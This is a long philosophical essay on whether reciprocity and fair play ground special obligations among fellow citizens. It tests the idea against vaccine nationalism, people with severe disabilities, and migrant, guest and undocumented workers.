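People who produce security together also have to decide how to produce it. They may disagree about whether to rely on draftees or volunteers, or whether to buy attack helicopters or long-range bombers. Klosko thinks a vote is the fair way to settle such disagreements, as in Alicia's case. Under his equal participation rule, everyone whom the state requires to contribute to essential public goods should have an equal right to take part in decisions about producing and enjoying them. In a large country, this probably means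 representative democracy.

### From the vote to the welfare state

A right to vote is worth little to people who can't use it. Klosko mentions workers in the industrial revolution whose fourteen- or sixteen-hour days left them no time to exercise their rights. Similarly, a cleaner in Stockholm needs an education and enough income to have some evenings free to follow politics. If Sweden requires her to help provide its defense, it owes her these things. It doesn't owe them to a cleaner in Niger on the same ground, because she isn't helping to defend Sweden and has no vote there.

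This argument gives fellow citizens a special claim without first settling how wealth should be divided, but the claim is limited. Klosko accepts that caps on campaign spending could protect the cleaner's political influence without equalizing incomes. Much of what welfare states do also has little to do with voting. A hip replacement, for example, may spare a retired man years of pain without making him a better-informed voter.

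An earlier argument, in Klosko's *Multiple Principles of Political Obligation* (2004), covers the hip replacement more easily. Klosko held that fairness can't require people to pay for services that benefit only others. Welfare benefits everyone to the extent that it keeps the poor from disrupting public order, but most programs go far beyond that. He justified the rest by mutual aid, a natural duty to help people in severe need when this takes only a modest sacrifice. He wasn't sure how much this duty could require, and suggested it might be 10 percent of income, or only 2 or 3 percent.

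People have this duty toward everyone, which raises the particularity problem again. Klosko's solution was reciprocity. In his example, a taxpayer named Grey couldn't live safely unless his poor compatriots also obeyed the law, so he is justified in showing them special concern in return. But in this argument, need creates the duty, and reciprocity only directs it toward particular people. That hardly seems enough to justify spending all the money on compatriots. If Grey owes 3 percent of his income to people in severe need, he has a reason to favor those who have helped him, but the others are still in need.

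By 2008, Klosko had found more support for redistribution in his condition that a scheme must distribute its benefits and burdens fairly. Its members should have an equal say in choosing the standard of fairness, and the scheme must then meet it. This requirement covers defense, the courts, and the economic activity they make possible, but not whatever people produce by their own effort and initiative. Klosko says that other principles, such as natural duties, may apply to what people produce in this way.

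He admits that the line is extremely hard to draw, but he thinks we could draw it by studying the economy carefully. The engineer's example suggests that we couldn't, because her million euros depend on both her design and the courts, and no study could determine how much came from each.

The vote is also a problem, because if most Swedes decided that market prices were fair, the requirement might give the cleaner only what she needs to take part in politics. Klosko could reply, as he suggested in 2004, that voters may choose only among acceptable principles of distribution. But then her protection would depend on what makes a principle acceptable, and he doesn't specify that.

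The 2008 argument is still an improvement in one respect, because the cleaner's claim comes from what Sweden demands of her and so doesn't have to compete for a share of Grey's 3 percent. But Sweden must still weigh her claim against the needs of people in Niger when it sets its budget, and Klosko deliberately leaves that comparison for another occasion. He thinks rich countries' present priorities are largely justified if they owe the global poor only enough to survive, but that they must do much more to reduce inequality between countries if they owe the poor justice.

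Arneson uses the example of a potluck supper to criticize basing compatriot preference on fairness. Klosko replies that the example is too trivial, since people can do without a supper but not without security. This is a good reason to think that citizens have a weighty duty to provide security, but it doesn't follow that whatever they can claim in return is equally weighty. For example, even if Sweden's defense is indispensable, the cleaner's free evenings are less urgent than food for a child in Niger.

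### Goodin on mutual-benefit societies

Goodin (1988), in *What Is So Special about Our Fellow Countrymen?*, points out that international law often requires a state to be more careful about harming foreigners than about harming its own citizens. We might expect the opposite if fellow citizens have stronger duties to one another than to foreigners. Britain may requisition a British ship in Dutch waters, but except in an extreme emergency it may not requisition a Dutch ship in British waters. A state may dam a river inside its territory at the expense of citizens downstream, but it may not do the same to foreigners when the river crosses a border.

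This makes sense if a state is a mutual-benefit society. Members may impose burdens on one another because each gains overall, while outsiders have no claim to the benefits and need not bear the burdens. Taxes and conscription fit this model well. The dam fits less easily, though Goodin allows that someone might show that such projects benefit everyone in the long run.

He objects that states don't choose their members on the basis of mutual benefit. Foreign workers often put more into a society than they take out, yet many societies still deny them the full benefits of membership. A citizen with a severe disability from birth may always take out more than she puts in, but the state doesn't expel her.

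Citizenship might be defended as a convenient, rough substitute for contributions, which are hard to measure. Goodin agrees that some such substitute may be necessary, but he thinks these two exceptions are clear enough to correct. We can't explain the disabled citizen's benefits as insurance either, because people born without her disability already know that they don't need to insure against it.

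The case of the foreign worker doesn't refute the model, because a defender of the model can say that states treat him unjustly. Klosko seems committed to this view. His equal participation rule applies to everyone who has to contribute, and he says that people owe these preferences to one another as fellow participants, not as fellow citizens. The priority he defends is therefore not really a priority for fellow citizens.

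The disabled citizen is a harder case, because hardly anyone thinks the state should exclude her. Fair play is less harsh than the model Goodin describes, since it requires people only to do their part, not to produce a net gain. The cleaner does her part by obeying the law and paying her taxes, even if her medical care costs more than she will ever pay. But some people can't do even that, and their claims would need another basis.

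### Vaccines that one country paid for

Reciprocity might give citizens a claim to a share of what they have produced together without giving their state general permission to put them first. Similarly, friends who grow vegetables together may divide the harvest among themselves, but it doesn't follow that they may keep strangers away from the last loaves in a bakery.

Suppose Westland and Eastland are equally rich, and each has two million old people at high risk from a new virus. Westland's taxes have paid for two million doses of a vaccine, while Eastland decided not to fund any. Either a general license or a claim to a share of the product would let Westland vaccinate its own people first. This seems fair, since Eastland could have paid too.

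Suppose that a charity has donated the doses to both countries, and the ship carrying them happens to dock in Westland. Nobody in Westland helped to produce them. If Westland had a general license to prefer its members, it could apparently keep them all, which seems plainly unfair. A defender of the license could say that it covers only resources to which Westland is already entitled. But the defender would then have to explain what creates that entitlement, and in the original case Westland was entitled to the doses because it had paid for them.

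Muralidharan, Schaefer and colleagues (2022) defend a claim of this kind in *Funder priority for vaccines*. Several governments heavily funded the covid vaccines of companies such as Moderna, and the chief executive of Sanofi suggested that countries that paid should get some priority. Muralidharan and colleagues agree, based on what they call a weak Lockean claim, after John Locke's idea that people acquire a right to things by working on them.

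There are good reasons to think the claim is weak. *Relational solidarity and COVID-19* points out that no single government or company pays the whole cost of developing a vaccine, because other governments, state-funded institutions and charities also contribute. A country that paid a third of the cost can hardly claim all the doses on this ground. Eastland might also stop being a free rider by offering to pay its share now, including a share of what Westland spent on vaccines that failed. Westland could still say that it took the risk before anyone knew whether any vaccine would work, and did so to protect its people early. That seems enough to let it go first when the need is equal, but perhaps not when Eastland's need is much greater.

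Suppose that Eastland is poor and has no vaccine, while Westland has ten million doses, enough for its whole population. Giving the first two million to the old would bring Westland's deaths down to the level of a bad flu season. The other eight million would prevent 500 more deaths in Westland or 9,000 in Eastland. *On the Ethics of Vaccine Nationalism* (2021) proposes that governments may keep only the doses they need, along with reasonable public health measures, to bring their residents' deaths down to about that level. After that, they must do their part to share. Westland could therefore keep the first two million doses but not all of the rest. The proposal makes no exception for countries that raised taxes to pay for the research.

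This is still a priority for members, though a limited one. In Carnegie Council's *The Ethics of Global Vaccine Distribution, Part One, with Cécile Fabre* (2021), the philosopher Cécile Fabre says that the more plausible kind of nationalism bases such priority on living together under the authority of the same state, not on nationality. Klosko's exchange of obedience for protection can help explain both the priority and its limit. Westland has ordered its residents to stay home for months, and in return it owes them enough protection for an acceptable life. It doesn't owe them the lowest possible risk, and people who carry on normally through a bad flu season evidently find that level of risk acceptable. The same reasoning doesn't entitle Westland to the charity's doses, because Eastland's government owes its own residents protection too.

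Other writers defend a limited priority without saying exactly where it ends. *Allocating a COVID-19 Vaccine* holds that governments have a right and a duty to secure vaccine for their citizens first, but that doing so without an adequately funded effort to supply the rest of the world is unethical. Ferguson and Caplan (2020), in *Love thy neighbour?*, consider limited partiality part of justice. According to *Global Interdependence, Just Vaccine Allocation, and Compensatory Justice*, they hold that duties to everyone do not automatically outweigh duties to fellow members. Duties to everyone may still outweigh them in most actual cases. To justify keeping the last eight million doses, Westland would have to count each resident's life as worth at least eighteen lives in Eastland. It is hard to believe that obeying the same laws and paying the same taxes could make that much difference.

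Money makes it harder to keep the two kinds of claim apart. Residents also jointly produce tax revenue, which Westland could use to outbid everyone else for doses made abroad. A share in the product would then give Westland much the same advantage as a general license. Gadomski, quoted in Omnia's *Nationalism in Times of Crisis*, objects that when the richest countries are first in line, other countries don't have an equal opportunity. This seems right even if Westland came by its money fairly, just as a hospital shouldn't auction its last ventilator even if a rich family is entitled to the savings it would bid.

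A pandemic may also change who the contributors are. Klosko included measures against disease among the goods that people everywhere might someday have to provide together. If Eastland's residents also stay home for months, and this slows the spread of the virus to Westland, they have made a considerable sacrifice that helped to protect people there. Westland would then have a reason to send them vaccine even if they were no worse off than its own residents.

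## Members who cannot contribute

In Klosko's account, citizens exchange obedience for protection, so Westland has a reason to vaccinate the old people who stayed home when the government told them to. But some old people have never obeyed an order, because a brain injury at birth left them unable to understand one. Westland would presumably vaccinate them too, and few people would consider this a favor rather than something they are owed. If people have claims on their fellow citizens because they contribute to what all of them share, it is hard to see what claim these people have.

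Four people live in the same town. Marta uses a wheelchair and keeps the books for a building firm. Leo has an intellectual disability. He follows the rules of daily life, but he has never had a job and couldn't manage a contract. Ida is two years old. Jonas, who is thirty, suffered severe brain damage at birth. He feels pain and comfort, but he can't follow a rule and doesn't seem to know one person from another.

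### The exclusion objection

Allen Buchanan made the objection in "Justice as Reciprocity versus Subject-Centered Justice" (1990), which Farrelly (2004) excerpts in the reader *Contemporary Political Theory*. He criticizes the reciprocity thesis, the view that people have rights to a share of society's resources only if they contribute, or at least could contribute, to the gains from cooperation. He describes two versions. David Gauthier starts from self-interest and treats moral principles as the terms of a rational bargain, so people with nothing to offer are entitled to nothing. The other version appeals to fairness, as Hart did, and says that others owe an individual a return "only insofar as that individual is a contributor".

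Both versions deny Jonas any right to support, even in a rich country that could easily care for him. Gauthier extends the thesis to all moral rights, and Buchanan points out that using Jonas in experiments on pain would then violate none of his rights. Ida does better, because she could contribute one day. But if she had an illness that would kill her before she was ten, she would be in Jonas's position, and nobody thinks a children's hospital owes less to its dying patients.

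Fair play doesn't have to lead to this. As Buchanan says, someone can believe that taking part in a scheme creates special rights and that people have other rights simply as persons. Sangiovanni likewise thinks that claims to basic necessities don't depend on reciprocity. But if Jonas does nothing to help provide basic collective goods, his fellow citizens owe him only what they owe a stranger abroad. They must not let him starve, but they need not limit the inequality between his life and theirs. This is a more serious problem for Sangiovanni than the experiments, because his theory does seem to imply it.

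Buchanan also argues that a society's institutions help determine who can contribute. Someone with dyslexia and a mild intellectual disability may be unable to take part in an economy that runs on written contracts, but might do well among hunter-gatherers. The more complicated economy benefits more capable people while excluding less capable people. Choosing between such arrangements is a question of justice, and a theory about what contributors owe one another can't settle it, because the choice determines who the contributors are. Schmidtz (2012) quotes Buchanan on this point in *The Limits of Reciprocity*. Schmidtz thinks reciprocity is at the core of a just society, but that any single principle is only one element of justice.

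According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Disability and Justice* (2013), Buchanan and his coauthors later compared full inclusion to a family that plays only the card games its youngest child can understand, so that the adults get tired of Go Fish. *Disability and Justice* replies that this assumes everyone has to join in every activity, whereas a society has many activities and nobody takes part in all of them. Some changes that would help Leo, such as simpler instructions and flexible hours, would help other workers too. This is a good answer for Leo, whose exclusion results partly from other people's choices, but it doesn't help Jonas, who couldn't take part in any economy.

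### Nussbaum's criticism of Rawls

The parties who choose Rawls's principles don't know their own place in society, but they know that everyone in it is "fully cooperating" throughout adult life. Rawls leaves people with severe and permanent disabilities for a later, legislative stage. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the parties therefore know that they don't represent anyone with such disabilities, and so have no reason to make sacrifices for them.

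Martha Nussbaum, in *Frontiers of Justice* (2006), argues that a theory of justice shouldn't make reciprocity central. *Citizenship, Ability, and Contribution* (2023) quotes her denial that productivity is "a main end of social life". On her view, justice applies wherever human beings live together, and everyone with human dignity is entitled to a decent life, which she spells out in a list of ten central capabilities. She also objects to Rawls's reliance on the two moral powers. Some people who can't form an explicit plan of life or grasp an abstract principle are still capable of what she calls "complex forms of reciprocity".

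Rawls's defenders think he can include more people than this suggests. Samuel Freeman points out that Rawls treated the moral powers as sufficient for having claims of justice, not as necessary. Buchanan exempts Rawls from his own attack, and reports that Rawls confirmed in conversation that free and equal persons have claims of justice whether or not they contribute. Henry Richardson argues that the choice of principles doesn't depend on any premise about reciprocity. Nussbaum replies that without one the theory would no longer be a contract theory.

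Rawls could perhaps drop reciprocity. Sangiovanni would find that much harder, because reciprocity is his reason for thinking that egalitarian obligations stop at the border.

### Paying taxes and keeping the law

Sangiovanni replies that most disabled people do contribute. In *Revising Sangiovanni's reciprocity-based internationalism*, Heaney describes how Sangiovanni applies his own theory to the disability rights movement. Disabled citizens obey the law, pay taxes and help maintain social norms, but they lack "the basic capabilities to engage others, on an equal footing". They face stairs, inflexible working hours, hostile attitudes and extra expenses. If the town hall has no ramp, a taxpayer who uses a wheelchair is helping to pay for a building she can't enter. On this view, a ramp is part of the fair return others owe her, rather than compensation for her bad luck.

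This explains why Marta might resent being offered charity. Leo pays no income tax, but he obeys the law, and Sean Aas argues in *You Didn't Build That* (2019) that this is enough to count as contributing. Basic institutions exist only because people comply with them, so everyone who complies makes a relevantly equal contribution to what those institutions produce. Aas also counts people who can't follow our rules but could have followed simpler ones, because the rest of us imposed that inability on them. He leaves open what we owe people like Jonas, who couldn't comply under any system.

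Suppose Jonas also uses a wheelchair, and the steps of the town's clinic keep both him and Marta out. If her complaint is that she has done her part and can't use what she helped pay for, he has no such complaint. Yet the steps seem to wrong them both in much the same way. Sangiovanni has identified one way the steps are unfair to Marta, but it may not be the main one.

*Citizenship, Ability, and Contribution* objects that compliance is hardly a contribution. Following rules is mostly "refraining from throwing grit in the gears", and people criticize those who don't do it rather than valuing those who do. This overlooks how much some people sacrifice to comply. The hungry man who walks past the engineer's warehouse gives up a good deal to obey the law, and she benefits from it. But the objection is right about compliance that requires no sacrifice. Jonas has never broken into a warehouse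 either, and counting this as a contribution would remove the element of sacrifice from fair play.

### Wider kinds of reciprocity

Becker (2005), in *Reciprocity, Justice, and Disability*, defends a broader notion of reciprocity. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he argues that even a "tough crowd" of selfish bargainers would agree to provide for disabled people, because they know that they and the people they love are vulnerable. Otsuka defends collective pensions in a similar way. People at the start of their working lives don't know who will fall ill or outlive their savings, so each can expect to gain from sharing the risk.

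Otsuka's bargainers are already adults, so their agreement covers an accident at forty but not Jonas's injury at birth. Becker's mention of loved ones suggests a way to include him. Suppose one child in a thousand will need lifelong care costing 2 million. Expectant couples could insure one another for 2,000 each, and many would gladly do so. They would have to agree before the birth, because afterward almost all of them would know they didn't need the insurance. This was Goodin's objection to treating such benefits as insurance.

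This protects Jonas only if his parents took part. A baby left at a hospital door by parents who never joined would have no claim. Even when the parents did join, they made the agreement with other parents, so the claim seems to be theirs and not the child's. The encyclopedia adds that selfish bargainers may be less generous than Becker hopes. He wants them to count "active rational agency" as part of health, but they might care only about survival and comfort. Leo would then get medicine but no help in running his own life.

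Lister (2010), in *Justice and Reciprocity*, distinguishes people who can't contribute from people who won't. He thinks the point of sharing fairly is to create a relationship in which people recognize one another as equals. Someone who could do his part but refuses fails to recognize the others as equals, while someone who can't do it shows no disrespect. We therefore need assurance only that those who can reciprocate will. Leo has the same claim to the benefits of cooperation as anyone else, even if his care costs more than he could ever produce. Lister adds that society owes disabled people the services they need to take part in social life, because otherwise they would depend on particular people who could dominate them.

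This view is attractive, but it no longer treats reciprocity as a return for benefits. Leo's fellow citizens share with him because he is willing to do his part, and a willing foreigner might ask why her willingness isn't enough too.

Lister also accepts that his view excludes anyone who is completely incapable of mutual recognition, except perhaps people who once had the capacity or will have it later. Ida is therefore included, as is a retired teacher with dementia, but Jonas is not. Lister doesn't consider this a flaw. Jonas's fellow citizens still have a duty of humanity not to make him suffer pointlessly, and Lister thinks that extending justice to everyone would weaken what it requires. A principle as egalitarian as Rawls's could require spending vast resources on tiny improvements in Jonas's condition. Lister notes that Nussbaum, who does include people like Jonas, considers replacing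 Rawls's principle with an "ample social minimum". He is probably right that the two are connected, but this means that his own view protects equality among the other citizens partly by leaving Jonas out.

### Companionship as a contribution

Christie Hartley's relationship model counts more people as contributors. As *Citizenship, Ability, and Contribution* describes it, Hartley asks whether someone has the "capacity for engagement", the ability to recognize others as responsive, animate beings and to communicate this to them. People with this capacity can be companions and build relationships of trust. Hartley considers such relationships direct contributions to society because they help to make possible the mutual respect on which a society founded on reciprocity depends. Eva Kittay, who has criticized Rawls for neglecting dependency, makes a similar point about her own daughter, who will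 never repay society materially. Kittay says that her daughter's sweetness and love enrich everyone who lets her touch their lives.

On this view, Leo is a contributor, and so is Ida, who laughs when her neighbor waves. Jonas is not, if he really can't tell that anyone is there. In her latest statement of the model, Hartley seems to accept any sort of communication, so it might be enough that Jonas grows calm when someone holds his hand. But a dog communicates far more than that, so this standard might count dogs as contributors too.

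It is also unclear why Leo's friendship should create obligations for people who have never met him. His sister and his neighbors benefit from his company, but the engineer doesn't. Even his neighbors enjoy it outside any scheme with rules, much as passersby enjoy the street musician. Hartley can say that the engineer benefits from living in a society where people respect one another. That is true, but it is hard to identify Leo's share in producing this benefit, or to believe that his claim to decent housing depends on that share.

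*Citizenship, Ability, and Contribution* argues for a more demanding notion of contribution, as something a person chooses to do because she knows that someone else values it. It draws on 2016 interviews with eleven professionals in Ontario who help adults with significant cognitive disabilities make their own choices. They reported that full citizenship meant having something worthwhile to offer and being able to offer it in relationships that everyone involved values. None thought paid work was necessary. The evidence is secondhand and from a small group, as the article acknowledges, but it is some reason to think that people like Leo want more than to have their needs met.

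The article criticizes Nussbaum on the ground that a society that doesn't expect Leo to contribute may not create opportunities for him to do so. Nussbaum can answer that her list of capabilities already includes opportunities to work. The article replies that she offers them for Leo's benefit, and so treats him as a recipient instead of someone who can benefit others.

But Leo needs these opportunities before he can contribute anything, so the duty to provide them can't be a return for his contributions. The article accepts this and compares the support he needs with the schools and vaccines that help children develop into citizens. Reciprocity may describe the relationship Leo hopes to have with other citizens, but something else has to explain why they must help him achieve it.

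### An earthquake in the European Union

Miklós Zala argues that Sangiovanni's theory has the same problem when the members are countries. Sangiovanni thinks member states of the European Union owe one another less than fellow citizens do. To work out what they owe, he asks how they would insure themselves against the risks that integration creates, such as the risks of joining a monetary union.

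Zala imagines an earthquake that devastates one of the poorer eastern member states. Integration didn't cause the earthquake, so Sangiovanni's insurance doesn't cover it. Yet Zala thinks that another eastern member, even one that isn't well off, would have a stronger duty of justice to help than a much richer country outside the Union. He also thinks a theory built on productive contributions fails any member that is unable to do its part in providing the Union's collective goods. He would replace it with a version of Hartley's model, which emphasizes fraternity and equal status. His point is that a member can be valuable without producing as much as the others, not that states have to be companions.

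The earthquake shows that Sangiovanni's insurance is too narrow, not that reciprocity fails. Any member might have an earthquake or a flood, so all could gain by agreeing to help one another. The damaged country has presumably also kept the Union's rules for years, which makes it more like Marta after an accident than like Jonas. A closer parallel to Jonas would be a member that had never been able to apply the Union's rules and never would be. Zala would say that the others owe it help out of fraternity, but he would then have to explain what makes it a member. Sangiovanni's answer was that members are those who provide things for one another.

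### Duties that are not a return for anything

Some philosophers accept that reciprocity leaves Jonas out and base his claims on something else. Jonathan Quong appeals to the natural duty to aid people in distress, which the state may enforce. According to *Citizenship, Ability, and Contribution*, Cynthia Stark reads Rawls's principles as covering people who can cooperate, and leaves room for further principles to meet the needs of those who can't. Christopher Lowry proposes a second set of principles, which concern basic needs and don't depend on contribution.

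This approach covers everyone, even Jonas and the dying child. But it brings back the particularity problem, because a duty of aid doesn't explain why Jonas's own state, rather than another, should care for him. Lowry's second set of principles begins to answer this, because it concerns how a society uses its collective power to meet its members' needs. Jonas's state decides where he may live and who may make decisions for him. *Disability and Contractual Expectations* argues that theorists should give fiduciary and caring ideals due weight alongside contractual ones. A fiduciary, such as a guardian, must look after another person's interests, and a guardian's duties don't depend on whether the child can do anything in return.

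### Thin and thick contribution

The engineer owes her poorest neighbor something in return because he follows a rule, gives something up to do so, and makes her richer as a result. A thin notion of contribution includes more people by dropping some of these conditions. Leo obeys the law, though he may give up little by doing so. His friendship doesn't follow a common rule, and the engineer gets nothing from it. If living somewhere without disturbing anyone were enough, Jonas would count too, but the engineer would have nothing to repay him for. Under such a thin notion, a great many foreigners, and perhaps machines, would also be contributors.

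A thick notion of contribution, such as work or service that people choose to do for others, easily explains why contributors have a complaint when they get little in return. But it excludes Jonas and, for now, Ida. If it required paid work, it would also exclude Leo.

Sangiovanni could adopt a thick notion and let another principle cover the people it excludes. If that principle entitled Jonas to equality, then contributing would not be necessary for egalitarian claims, and Sangiovanni would need a new reason to deny them to foreigners. If it entitled Jonas only to have his basic needs met, he would be a lesser member of his own society.

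That matters in practice, even though Jonas's care could easily cost several times an equal share of the national income, because a claim to have basic needs met doesn't grow as the country gets richer. Other people's homes and hospitals could improve for decades while his stayed the same, as long as he was fed, warm and free of pain. If his sister's living conditions had stayed the same for that long, she could complain that she wasn't getting a fair return on her work and taxes. On this view, nobody could make that complaint for Jonas.

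## Foreigners and migrants who contribute

Jonas is a citizen who has never been able to contribute. Samira, a Moroccan citizen, has assembled the engineer's valves in Lyon for twelve years, paying French taxes and obeying French law. If people have claims on one another because they contribute, Samira's claims should be as strong as those of the French citizen working beside her. Other foreigners contribute for one season at a time, without permission to be in the country, or without ever entering it.

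### Residents who are not citizens

Sangiovanni agrees about Samira. In his contribution to Ferrera and Bauböck's *Should EU citizenship be duty-free?* (2017), he says that legal residents from outside the European Union have the same duties and claims as citizens, even if they don't work, because they take part in the life of the society to the same extent. The egalitarian obligations he defends therefore hold among the people who live in a state and sustain it, whatever their citizenship.

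The political theorist Joseph Carens defends most of the same rights one at a time in BBVA OpenMind's *Immigration and Citizenship*. He argues that people who must pay into a pension or unemployment fund should be able to draw on it, and that it would be unfair to shut residents out of the schools and hospitals their taxes help fund. Carens thinks settled residents should have every right that citizens have, except perhaps the rights to vote and hold high office. He notes that Europe and North America already come close to this.

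Critics of immigration often doubt that newcomers pay enough in taxes to cover the benefits they receive. Fortune (2026) reports a study by the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, which found that immigrants, including those who have become citizens, made up 14.7 percent of the American population in 2023 and paid 17.3 percent of the taxes. *Welfare Use by Immigrants and the U.S.-Born, 2024* (Camarota and Zeigler 2026) found that households headed by immigrants were significantly more likely to use programs for people with low incomes. Both findings could easily be true, since the second study left out Social Security and Medicare, the federal pension and health programs for the old, and the Cato study found that immigrants cost much less than other Americans in old-age benefits.

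Neither matters much to Samira's claims, since fair play doesn't require anyone to pay in more than they take out.

### Guest workers

Michael Walzer uses the example of guest workers in the early 1970s. Countries such as Switzerland and West Germany needed people for exhausting and dangerous jobs, but employers didn't want to raise wages enough to attract citizens. They recruited young people from poorer countries on fixed contracts, often housed them in barracks without their families, and expected them to leave if they lost their jobs. The host country gained adult workers whose schooling another country had paid for, and most would go home before they grew old.

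According to Pomona College's *Who Is a Member?*, Walzer concludes that a country must offer full membership to guest workers, who are members in all but name. His main reason is that they live under the host country's laws. The government controls where they work and how long they stay, and they have no say in what it does. Walzer compares them to the metics of ancient Athens, resident foreigners who had to help defend the city but had no political rights. He thinks the guest workers' one-time agreement to come would be enough only for a market transaction. A government can change its rules at any time, so it needs the continuing consent of the people it rules.

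Walzer's complaint is not really an argument from reciprocity, because it applies in full even to a guest worker who has contributed very little. Suppose a guest worker's employer goes bankrupt the week he arrives, and he spends the rest of his permit looking for another job. He is still as much at the mercy of the police as other guest workers are.

Carens is more willing to allow temporary worker programs. He thinks guest workers should have the same working conditions as citizens and should share in any insurance tied to employment, or receive compensation if the state leaves them out. They should also be able to use most public services. But he thinks the state may exclude them for a time from programs mainly meant for redistribution, such as income support and social housing. He admits that guest workers help pay for these programs through their taxes, but he says the programs don't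 base benefits on contributions, so excluding recent arrivals is ungenerous but not unfair.

Sangiovanni can't draw the line there, because redistribution is how a state gives contributors the fair division he thinks they are owed. He could reasonably say that a worker who helps sustain France for nine months has a claim to nine months' worth of equality. That claim would be smaller than Samira's but larger than Carens requires.

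Carens holds that a person's claim to stay in a country grows with each year spent there, so a state that keeps renewing a temporary visa must eventually make it permanent. He cites a 2003 European directive that recommended permanent residence for non-EU nationals after five years. But it isn't obvious what the years are supposed to measure. Farid has worked in France for nine months of every year for two decades, or fifteen years in total. He lives in a dormitory and spends the winters with his wife and children in Tunisia. A foreign student who has spent six years in Paris may have contributed much less but have a French partner and no close friends anywhere else. One contribution to Crooked Timber's *The Ethics of Immigration symposium* similarly raises the question of whether length of residence counts in the same way for short-term workers and students as it does for other migrants.

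Farid has the better claim if the years are meant to measure contribution, but the student probably does if they are meant to measure how far someone's life has become tied to a place. Farid's tax records would measure his contribution more accurately than the years do. Carens mostly has the second idea in mind, since he bases the claim to citizenship on social membership and the right to a voice in the laws one lives under.

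In *An Argument for Guest Worker Programs*, Hidalgo uses reciprocity to defend giving guest workers fewer rights. He says compatriots have a special duty to limit inequality among themselves because they jointly provide public goods. Large-scale immigration of unskilled workers may make this duty harder to fulfill. He cites disputed research by the economist George Borjas, who found that immigration had cut the wages of some low-skilled Americans by nearly 9 percent. But rich countries also have duties to the world's poor, and he doubts that aid alone can fulfill them. An unskilled Salvadoran who moves to the United States can go from earning about $1,200 a year to $18,000. Hidalgo therefore proposes admitting many such people with civil liberties and emergency health care, but without public pensions, welfare, the vote, a free choice of jobs or a right to stay.

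Hidalgo's reason for the special duty undermines his conclusion. If the duty holds among compatriots because they provide public goods together, it should also cover guest workers once they start paying taxes and obeying the law. His argument is better on the question of how many people to admit. If voters would accept either ten Salvadorans with limited rights or two with full rights, insisting on full rights would cost each of the other eight $16,800 a year. Reciprocity can't settle that choice, because people who haven't arrived haven't contributed yet. But it does apply to the ten once they have started work, and their willingness to accept even worse terms doesn't make their terms fair, just as the willingness of Otsuka's hungry surfers to work in a sweatshop wouldn't make the sweatshop fair.

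### Working without papers

Lucía cleans offices in Houston and has no legal right to be there. Her employer withholds payroll taxes from her wages, including Social Security contributions. According to the Tax Policy Center's *Yes, Undocumented Immigrants Pay Taxes—and Receive Few Tax Benefits*, people in her position can't collect a Social Security pension or get Medicare health insurance.

The amounts are large. ITEP's *Tax Payments by Undocumented Immigrants* (2024), from the Institute on Taxation and Economic Policy, estimates that undocumented immigrants paid $96.7 billion in American taxes in 2022, or $8,889 per person. More than a third of this went to programs that bar them:

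| Program | Taxes from undocumented immigrants, 2022 |
|---|---|
| Social Security | $25.7 billion |
| Medicare | $6.4 billion |
| Unemployment insurance | $1.8 billion |

USAFacts cites a Congressional Budget Office estimate that about half of undocumented immigrants pay federal, state and local taxes. Those who do have about as clear a complaint of unfairness as reciprocity can provide. Lucía uses the roads, and the fire department would come if her apartment were burning, but she gets nothing for her pension contributions, which help to support retired citizens who will never have to do the same for her.

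An obvious objection is that fair play means following the rules, and Lucía broke them. She took a place that other people are still waiting for, much as Alicia would take an exemption from the army while everyone else entered the lottery. This may well be unfair to the people in line, but breaking one rule doesn't cancel what she has done under the others. A citizen who has served a sentence for burglary still collects the pension she paid for. If the government doesn't want to pay Lucía a pension, it could refund her contributions. The objection also doesn't apply to people who came lawfully. ITEP (2026) describes the elimination of coverage for immigrants with legal status as unprecedented, and those who have paid for such coverage have the same complaint as Lucía.

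Carens accepts, at least for the sake of argument, that a state may deport people who have settled without permission. But he argues in *The Rights of Irregular Migrants* (2008) that they are entitled, while they remain, to their wages, to protection at work and to schooling for their children. He wants a "firewall" between the officials who protect these rights and those who enforce immigration law. Without one, Lucía would risk deportation by reporting an employer who kept her pay, so her right to that pay would be of little use to her.

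He also thinks she eventually gains a right to stay. Opinio Juris' *Amnesty for Undocumented Immigrants* (2009) quotes his proposal of an individual right to legal status after a fixed period, "such as five to seven years." The legal scholar Gerald Neuman objects that this forbids officials to ask whether someone has formed ties to the country. Linda Bosniak, another legal scholar, finds the length of the wait arbitrary and doesn't want basic rights to depend on it.

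Reciprocity supports Bosniak's view on wages, since an employer owes Lucía for Monday's work even if she arrived the day before. It is a worse guide to who should be allowed to stay. A government that applied it to that decision might require seven years of tax returns, which would exclude a woman whose employer had always insisted on paying her in cash and another who had spent those years at home with small children.

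### Alan's mine

Samira, Farid and Lucía all spend at least part of the year in the country they contribute to. In *Revising Sangiovanni's reciprocity-based internationalism*, Heaney argues that people can have egalitarian claims without ever going there. He accepts Sangiovanni's account of what reciprocity requires and disagrees only about where reciprocity exists.

Heaney imagines Alan, a wealthy resident of state A, who owns a mineral mine in state B. The mine is consistently profitable, partly because B has no minimum wage, few safety rules and a low corporate tax. Bernardo works in the mine for very low pay, and B's institutions are too weak to give him much chance of shaping his own life. Alan spends his profits on his own plans. He also pays all his taxes in A, where they help fund courts and hospitals for everyone else.

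According to Heaney, Alan depends on Bernardo just as the rich in the nightwatchman state depend on their poorer neighbors. Such cases are common. Heaney cites Thomas Piketty's estimates that people outside Africa own about 20 percent of the continent's capital and perhaps half of its manufacturing capital. Heaney says Sangiovanni's defenders must therefore accept that egalitarian obligations cross borders, deny that these obligations exist in the nightwatchman state, or find a relevant difference between the two cases.

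Heaney claims that Alan, and owners like him, have egalitarian obligations to the people on whom they depend, and that governments should tax these owners' foreign profits to fulfill those obligations. He doesn't claim that everyone in B should have the same prospects as everyone in A.

Bernardo's acceptance of his wage doesn't show that it is fair, so Alan can't settle what he owes just by saying that he has already paid. The same was true when the engineer pointed to her employees' wages, because those wages depended on rules whose fairness was in question. Suppose each miner produces ore worth 100 a day, and machinery and transport cost 40. Bernardo gets 5 and Alan keeps 55. Bernardo accepts 5 because B has no minimum wage and there is no better job nearby. If B required Alan to pay 20, he would still make 40 a day from each miner.

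Still, the reply has more force here than it had in the nightwatchman state, where nobody paid the hungry man for walking past the engineer's warehouse. Sangiovanni's argument was largely about such unpaid compliance, whereas Heaney emphasizes Bernardo's labor, which Alan does pay for. If the wage were fair, it isn't clear that Alan would owe anything more for the work. Heaney's argument would be stronger if it relied on what Alan gets for free. Alan's mine is valuable only because people in B leave the ore alone and accept a foreigner's title to it, and an unemployed man in the next village contributes to this as much as Bernardo does.

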